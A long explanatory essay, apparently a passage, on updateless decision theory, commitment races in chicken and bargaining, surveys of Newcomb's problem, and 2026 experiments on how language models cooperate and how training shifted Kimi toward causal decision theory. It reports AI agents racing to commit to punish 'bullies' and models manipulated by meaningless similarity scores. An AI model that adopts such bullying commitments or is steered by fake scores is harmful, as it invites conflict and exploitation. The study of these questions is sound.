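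In 2023 Dai listed this puzzle among several open problems that had made UDT look less like a clear advance. In this puzzle, agents who reflect on CDT don't want to become more like UDT agents. If they always wanted to, that would be a strong argument for UDT.

Several people replied that the case shows nothing special about CDT. One said that you always have an advantage if others think their choices are tied to yours and you know they aren't. Another imagined a population of only UDT agents, with 99% in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. The agents in red rooms might reason that they could defect together while those in blue rooms still had good reason to cooperate. The red-room agents would then profit in the same way as the CDT agents. But the commenter added that if the agents learned their room colours only later, they should probably ignore the colours, as UDT requires, and cooperate.

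Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetrical. With 90% CDT agents and 10% UDT agents, the CDT agents would still defect and the UDT agents would gain nothing from being rare. If agents multiplied according to their payoffs, CDT agents would spread until only half the population followed UDT. Below half, UDT agents do better by defecting too, and everyone gets a payoff of 1.

A third reply was that UDT agents lose out because they act to benefit a larger group. If two groups each choose a strategy to maximise their own members' average, only the smaller group can gain by defecting. Dai doubted that this describes UDT agents, since one of them would rob another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. They cooperate because of how they reason about their choices, and they needn't care about each other.

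The researcher Vanessa Kosoy offered the most detailed proposal, a kind of haggling between learning agents. Each agent starts by demanding the highest payoff it could get, then gradually lowers its demand. Once a group of agents can guarantee its members' demands, that group fixes its strategy and the rest go on haggling. In the prisoner's dilemma, two very similar agents each demand a payoff of 3 at first, find that they can't both have it, and settle on cooperating for 2 each.

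Kosoy applied this to a three-player version of Dai's puzzle. Three identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two may settle for cooperating while the slow one defects. A CDT agent could therefore convert to slow haggling and be no worse off, which removes its reason for refusing to convert, but only by letting it go on exploiting the others. Slow haggling is also risky, because all three may defect if they lower their demands at very different speeds. While working this out, Kosoy withdrew some earlier claims about how efficient the outcomes would be, and called the idea half-baked.

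Kosoy's haggling leaves open how fast an agent should lower its demands, which depends partly on its prior. Dai said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy thinks some arbitrariness is unavoidable, because no theory can do best against every opponent. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other and will crash unless one swerves. Under any sane theory, a driver swerves if the other car has only a rock on the accelerator. Two drivers who followed an ideal theory would do something symmetrical, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock therefore does better against such a driver than another follower of the ideal theory would.

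The arithmetic of Dai's case is undisputed, but it gives UDT agents no reason to abandon UDT. A UDT agent that considered switching to CDT would expect the others like it to switch too, which would lower its average from 1.8 to 1. It therefore remains both cooperative and reflectively consistent, although a hidden minority can exploit its cooperation. The CDT agents would also keep their theory on reflection, so no one in this population switches.

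### Racing to commit

The two drivers are playing the game of chicken, which creates a different problem. Suppose the payoffs are these, with the first driver's payoff first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver who sees the other throw their steering wheel out of the window does best to swerve, for a payoff of 1. The driver who threw out the wheel gets 3, so each would like to do it first.

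Suppose both drivers will swerve if neither commits, and each thinks the other is 40% likely to commit before seeing what she does. If she commits, she gets 3 unless the other has committed too, for an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If she waits, she averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. So she commits by throwing out her steering wheel. The other driver reasons the same way, so they crash and each gets 0, though each would have got 2 if both had waited. Committing looks better to each driver as long as she thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit.

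The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences are tempted to commit early in many kinds of bargaining. They bully anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to anyone whose threat is credible. Each therefore benefits from committing before it learns of the others' commitments. What the agent knows when it commits matters, rather than the clock time, because it can also learn what another agent will do by thinking about it. Once it knows that the other won't back down, its own best response is to yield, so it may want to commit before it has thought very much. Demski describes a meeting between two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

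Kokotajlo gives an example in which both sides mean well. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demand outrageous, and their policy of punishing bullies locks them into a war that neither wanted.

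The two ideals conflict most when agents race to commit first. An agent that fixes its policy early will have nothing to regret later, judged by the standards it had when it committed. But to cooperate with a stranger, it has to work out what the stranger wants and how the stranger reasons, and it gains an advantage in the race by skipping that work.

Acausal reasoning might prevent some races. Two exact copies playing chicken know that they will both commit or both wait, so under EDT they wait and each get 2. Kokotajlo accepts that the danger is greatest between agents who don't think their decisions are closely tied. Another reader pointed out that a commitment is worthless if the other side never learns of it, so a driver could put on a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that blindfolding oneself is also a commitment, since it means acting on one's first guess about the other driver whatever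 she does.

Yudkowsky thinks that races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two agents have $10 to share and one considers an equal split fair. If the other demands $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise leave both with nothing. The second agent then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half. In the game of chicken above, a driver facing someone without a steering wheel could go straight slightly more than a third of the time. The other driver then averages less than 2 and would have done better not to commit.

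Yudkowsky's rule makes bullying unprofitable, but following it lowers the driver's own payoff. Once the other driver has no steering wheel, she would get 1 by swerving and averages only about 2/3 by following the rule. She therefore needs a reason to follow it beyond the consequences of her choice, and an updateless agent has one if it expected others to predict its policy.

Yudkowsky's rule also depends on a standard of fairness, and agents may disagree about that standard. Suppose one agent sincerely thinks her fair share is $6, and the other thinks it is $5. If the first demands $6 and the second follows Yudkowsky's rule, they end up with nothing about one time in six and lose around $1.67 between them on average. This loss is far milder than the war in Kokotajlo's example.

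Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for this one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural issue he can't resolve, and said he was only describing what a solution would have to look like. Dai also thinks that there may be no neat solution, and that agents may race as cleverly as they can while trading and cooperating where they can.

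The crash in chicken follows from the payoffs and the drivers' beliefs, so rational-looking agents can race and both lose. We can only guess whether powerful agents would hold such beliefs. Kokotajlo isn't certain that races will be a big problem, and expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle them better than people do. People have some success too. Most would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

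### Learning by thinking

An agent can sometimes gain by not acting on what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that the card is high, and has an incentive to be honest. Alice then loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that any card she hides is high, so each high card costs her $1 and her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. If Alice is a UDT agent, she therefore keeps a low card hidden, even though showing it would save her 25 cents this time.

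In February 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that the same thing happens with knowledge that comes from calculation. His example is a counterfactual mugging that depends on the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $1,000 to an agent who would have paid the $100 had it been even. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit gives each possibility a 50% chance, so being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An agent who calculates the digit, finds that it is even and acts on that knowledge will refuse to pay.

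The agent therefore has a reason not to let its choice depend on the digit. But knowing the digit might be useful for something else, and mathematical knowledge in general is useful for almost everything. Soto sees a fundamental trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of being updateless.

Both sides of the trade-off appear in a game of chicken against a rival who moves first and can predict the agent's policy. Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that the rival's program will back down if it predicts that the agent won't. The agent gets 3 if only the rival backs down and 0 if they crash, so a policy of going straight no matter what is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the agent's policy is instead to swerve whenever the rival goes straight, the rival will go straight and the agent will get 1. The agent therefore adopts the first policy. Then it studies the rival's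 program further and proves that the program never backs down. If the agent ignores the proof, it crashes and gets 0 because of an early mistake about mathematics. If it heeds the proof, it swerves and gets 1. But then its policy was never to go straight no matter what, and a rival of the kind it first expected would have predicted this and gone straight.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because the problem recurs in that decision. If how the agent decides depends on what it has learned, others can exploit this as before. If it doesn't, the agent is ignoring the information when it decides, which is what being updateless means.

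Yudkowsky objected to the idea of an agent that is afraid of information. On his account, an updateless agent learns freely and responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. It needs to stay ignorant only if some perverse agent sets out to punish it for knowing something. Soto agreed with this description but said the argument still holds, because the agent must decide in advance which of its later acts may depend on which discoveries, using early beliefs that may be poor. Agents with different early beliefs will make different choices and may fail to coordinate.

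They also disagree about whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto points out that as a machine gets better at Go, it can beat a human more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto suspects that bargaining is more like playing against the copy, and thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent agents would end up equally updateless or could easily avoid commitment races.

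One commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent ignores what it observes but takes into account what it calculates. It would pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging and refuse in the version with π, which the commenter thought acceptable in exchange for never having to fear its own thoughts. Soto doubted that observing and calculating can be sharply separated, and worried that other agents might not accept the compromise. If some of them commit before calculating, an agent that always takes its calculations into account will keep giving in to them.

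In single cases like these, arithmetic shows the conflict, since no policy does best both for an agent whose early beliefs are right and for one whose early beliefs are wrong. Soto's larger claim, that realistic agents cannot avoid the trade-off, rests on argument and on failed attempts to escape it. Unpublished work that Soto mentions suggests that updateless policies could do well in the long run if few facts are harmful to learn, but nobody knows whether this condition holds.

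### Revising an old commitment

An agent's early beliefs can also be incomplete. Demski and Garrabrant note that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and no realistic agent can. *Open-minded updatelessness* is about what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered.

A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the possibility if it had thought of it at the start. It corrects its prior accordingly and follows the policy that would have looked best then, but it still doesn't update on ordinary evidence.

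Suppose Alice plays chicken against the predicting rival and has never imagined that a rival might be "crazy" and go straight whatever she does. Her policy is to go straight, and she expects the rival to swerve. Instead she sees him go straight, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. If she now thinks she should have given this a probability of 80%, then going straight would have been worth only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from the start and swerving would have been worth 1, so she swerves.

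A sane rival could take advantage of this. If he foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy rivals and swerve, he will go straight. She then gets 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 3. She could refuse to revise her prior whenever revising it would let a rival exploit her, but then she would crash into the rivals who really are crazy. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that in some problems an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from such exploitation. The paper favors following the best policy, since Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had thought of everything at the beginning.

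In the comments, the person who first made the argument about commitment races objected that this would allow commitment races again. Agents could behave strangely just to make others aware of new threats, and the others would revise their priors and give in. One reply was that this only gives people a reason to tell Alice things she would have wanted to know from the start. The objector compared it to ordinary blackmail, where a victim who had known from the start that the threat was coming would also have wanted to give in.

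It isn't clear that an open-minded agent would want to stay open-minded. *Open-minded updatelessness* leaves this question for later work, but mentions some reasons why the agent might rewrite itself to be closed-minded. For example, others might find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. If so, an agent that stayed open-minded would give up reflective consistency in return for being able to correct its mistakes.

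As a more modest precaution, Soto suggests teaching an AI system some things that seem safe to know before it makes any commitments. One example is the safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves no side worse off however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The drivers could agree to fit their cars with thick padding, so that a crash is worth 0.5 to each instead of 0, and to drive exactly as they would have without it. The padding leaves both better off if they crash and changes nothing if they don't. They don't have to estimate how likely a crash is or agree on who should swerve.

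Driving as before is the hard part, because a milder crash makes going straight more tempting. With the padding, a driver who expects the other to go straight gives up only 0.5 by doing the same. The drivers therefore need a way to commit to ignoring the padding when deciding whether to swerve. Agents who can't communicate would also have to think of the same improvement independently, and each be confident that the other had adopted it.

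## What do people and language models choose?

Robert Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students before he published it. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, quotes his report that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly. Surveys and experiments have since measured the split, and researchers now give language models the same problems.

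The answers show which intuitions are common and whether agents cooperate with others like themselves, but not which choice is rational. If most people take one box, a causal theorist will conclude that most people get the problem wrong, and an evidential theorist will conclude the same if most people take both.

### Twenty friends and a thousand philosophers

Hofstadter hoped his twenty friends would see that they were all in the same position and choose C, but fourteen chose D. Each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each of the six cooperators earned 5 × $3 = $15. Each player would have earned $57 if all twenty had chosen C.

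The defectors may still have reasoned well, even by superrational standards. Suppose k of the other thirteen defectors would have chosen C if one defector had. She would then have earned $3 from each of them and from each of the six original cooperators, or 18 + 3k dollars. That is more than the $43 she earned by defecting only if k is at least 9. So she had reason to cooperate only if she thought most of the other defectors would have chosen C if she had.

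Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey. On Newcomb's problem, 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Of the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer. (A few people endorsed more than one.)

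Specialists lean much further towards two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the same survey, picks out 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. They know the arguments best, which is a reason to defer to them. But the users of LessWrong have also argued about the problem for years, and in a 2013 survey of more than a thousand of them, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. A majority in either group is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the two groups read different things and people may join a group partly because they already agree with it.

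### What the public chooses depends on the telling

People with no training in philosophy usually took one box in the early studies. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the figures. After a column by Martin Gardner set out the case for each side, 652 readers of *Scientific American* sent in their answers in 1974. The first controlled study, by MacCrimmon and Larson in 1979, had only 19 participants, some of whom may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. In 1992 Shafir and Tversky tried to rule out that idea by telling 40 people that a computer program had made the prediction from a database it already had.

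The paper then adds two experiments of its own, which came out in opposite ways.

| Who answered | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Magazine readers, 1974** | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| **MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979** | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| **Shafir and Tversky, 1992** | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| **First new experiment** | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| **Second new experiment** | 92 | 34% | 66% |

In both new experiments, participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. If a machine has predicted that they will refuse, it has already put $1 million in their bank account. The machine has made two million predictions without error. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to taking one box.

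The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. It explained that the machine predicts from information it collects about people before the show, it recruited participants through a different website, and it asked four questions instead of two to check that they understood the payoffs. The original two questions covered the cases in which the machine predicts correctly, and the new ones covered the cases in which it is wrong. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests that the added questions caused most of the difference in results. Answering all four takes participants through the full payoff table, which is where the dominance argument starts.

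That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because three things changed at once. Both experiments also excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing the checks, so the samples are small and may be unusual. Still, the two experiments show that a small change in presentation can turn a large majority for one box into a clear majority for two, so it would be rash to conclude that people naturally favor either choice.

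Shafir and Tversky thought their one-boxers engaged in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as though they could influence the prediction without believing that they could. The newer paper suggests that people may use a mental shortcut, treating any very strong correlation as if it were a causal link. An evidential theorist would say the same people treat a strong correlation as a reason to act, which requires no confusion about causes. The choices are consistent with all three explanations.

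Two-boxers are just as hard to interpret. Causal theorists such as Joyce distinguish what they would choose from what they would be glad to learn they had chosen. A causal theorist who takes both boxes and then forgets her choice should hope she took only one, because then she is almost certainly a millionaire. The new experiments asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice. Among two-boxers, 9 of 15 in the first experiment and 56 of 61 in the second said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Most of them chose as CDT recommends but didn't make a distinction that the theory relies on, so their answers are poor evidence that CDT describes how ordinary people think.

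### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

Two language models negotiating with each other may well be copies of the same model. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in earlier sections. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. The prompt defined this as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and said that both had the same information. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. At each step, each model gave its probabilities of cooperating and defecting ten times.

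When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the similarity figure, the models behaved in four different ways:

| Model | Response as the similarity figure rose |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | always defected |
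| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | cooperated 70% of the time at a figure of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | mixed the two acts throughout, cooperating slightly more as the figure rose |

The six models in the first row reached full cooperation at figures between 60% and 80%, a little above the 50% at which the similarity equilibrium switches from defection to cooperation.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated to earn more for themselves. Another model sorted the reasons they gave into 17 kinds. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent for every model at every level, while concern for the two players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the figure rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. The models' choices mostly fit these reasons, though what a model writes may not be what determines its choice. When Kundu and colleagues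 raised the benefit of cooperation to the other player from 2 to 5 or 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost every time at figures between 10% and 30%. The similarity equilibrium puts the thresholds at 20% and 10%. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number made no difference, as the theory also predicts. When Gemini had more time to reason, its switch from defection to cooperation became very sharp.

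The models that defected also used the similarity figure. When told that the other agent was 100% similar, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku both reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that both players will defect because they reason the same way. Hofstadter also started from the premise that the players will reach the same answer, but he used it to decide what the answer should be. The models first chose to defect by dominance, which Lewis would have endorsed, and then used the premise only to predict the other player.

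Other results are harder to reconcile with careful reasoning. "70% similar" and "30% different" should mean the same thing, but when the prompt gave the difference instead of the similarity, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku stopped altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In a three-player game, most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated far less, though the similarity equilibrium still puts the threshold at 50% for the payoffs they used.

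### Cooperating on the strength of coin tosses

A similarity score is only useful if it measures something relevant to the choice. Kundu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with five of the models and told them which test the score supposedly came from. Some of these tests looked relevant, such as a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, while others looked irrelevant, such as a career-interest questionnaire that asks how much one would like to drive a bus. The source of the score made little difference to how often the models cooperated, although Claude Haiku no longer went back to defecting at high scores once the source was named.

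Two of the supposed tests were pure noise. In one, an outside process tossed a coin 100 times for each agent and recorded the results as that agent's answers, ignoring anything the agent itself said. The other did the same with rolls of a die. Two agents whose coins agree 80% of the time have learned nothing about each other's reasoning. In terms of the earlier calculation, the score gives them no reason to think that p exceeds q. Gemini and Claude Haiku nevertheless cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as the noise they were, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. (GPT-5.4 mini defected as usual.)

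People make this kind of mistake too. Kundu and colleagues cite a psychology study in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday. But the models' mistake still weakens the case that they are good evidential reasoners, because a good evidential reasoner would ignore a number that carries no evidence about the other player. A model that responds to the word "similar" can also be exploited, since anyone who wants its cooperation can show it a high similarity score.

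To see what happens with real scores, the researchers gave the five models up to 150 questions from each of four tests and measured how often their answers agreed. They also had each model read another's answers and explanations and judge the similarity for itself. The models then played each other, knowing only the resulting score. Their average payoffs could range from 1, if everyone defected, to 2, if everyone cooperated:

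| Source of the score | Measured by agreement | Judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality questions** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Hard academic questions** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

So models from different companies do cooperate in a single play, without communication, a contract or the threat of punishment. On the academic questions, their answers agreed so rarely that nearly all of them defected based on the measured scores. But when the models read each other's explanations for the same questions, they judged themselves very similar, so they cooperated. Overestimating their similarity made them better off here because their opponents overestimated it too. Against an opponent that always defects, it would have lowered their score by one point each time.

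### Working out similarity from past play

An agent outside a laboratory will seldom receive a similarity score, but it may have seen how the other agent behaves. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied models in this position in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, also published in August. In simple social dilemmas where classical game theory predicts defection, models that planned their actions settled consistently into stable cooperation. They explain this by comparing the models to the embedded agents described earlier, which treat their own leaning towards cooperation as evidence about a similar partner.

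A more ordinary explanation for cooperation between agents with a shared history is that each returns the other's favours. The experiments Kundu and colleagues describe partly rule this out. Some models saw a full record of their games with each other, but others saw only how each of them had played against the same computer-controlled characters, so they had no favours to return. A model might still cooperate because its partner's record looks generous, rather than because that record is similar to the model's own. To separate these explanations, one would want to know how a model treats a partner that is selfish like itself, and how it treats one that is generous but quite unlike it.

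The two August studies test different abilities. A record of play contains much more information than a percentage score, so a model can use it to predict its partner directly. Kundu and colleagues hid such records from their players to isolate the effect of the score.

### More capable models lean towards EDT

The experiments so far measure what models do in a game, while DTBench tests how they answer multiple-choice questions about decision theory, mostly written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what a follower of a given theory would do in some situation. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer.

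Oesterheld and others found that models which do better on the first part tend to give EDT's answers on the second. Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The correlation was about 0.8 across all the models tested by then, 0.97 among Anthropic's own models, and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

This doesn't show that better reasoners converge on the truth, because among human philosophers, decision theorists favour two boxes more than others do. Newer models may also have read more of the online writing that favours one box, or picked up the view from other models' answers. "EDT" is a loose label here, because few of the questions separate EDT from FDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which theory is correct.

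### Training a model to defect against itself

The same note shows how easily training can shift a model's opinions in the other direction. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, one of the cooperators above, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. They gave it 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each hold their price or cut it, and each knows that the other is the same model reading the same instructions. Each scores 1 if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, it scores 2 and the other scores −1.

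For each version, Kimi produced 16 answers at a time. Each answer's score was its average result against the other 15, and training reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, for an average of (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, for an average of 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, as it does for any mixture of answers. It had converged after 70 rounds. Each answer would score 1 if the whole group cooperated and 0 if the whole group defected, but the method compares individual answers with the rest of the group held fixed, rather than comparing whole groups. CDT compares acts in the same way.

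Kimi's stated views changed too. It became 3.4 times as likely to endorse CDT as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Before training, none of Kimi's answers called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational, but afterwards 18 out of 20 did. Yet when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model still answered no every time, because its reasoning led it to agree with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational.

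The researchers designed the training to produce the effect efficiently. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on twin dilemmas directly, and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied games between models. Nobody has a good estimate of how strong it would be there, and further training might easily reverse the effect. But the experiment is a reason to be wary of treating any model's verdict as evidence about rationality. Kimi's verdict changed over those 70 rounds because of how the researchers had graded its answers, not because of any new argument for CDT.
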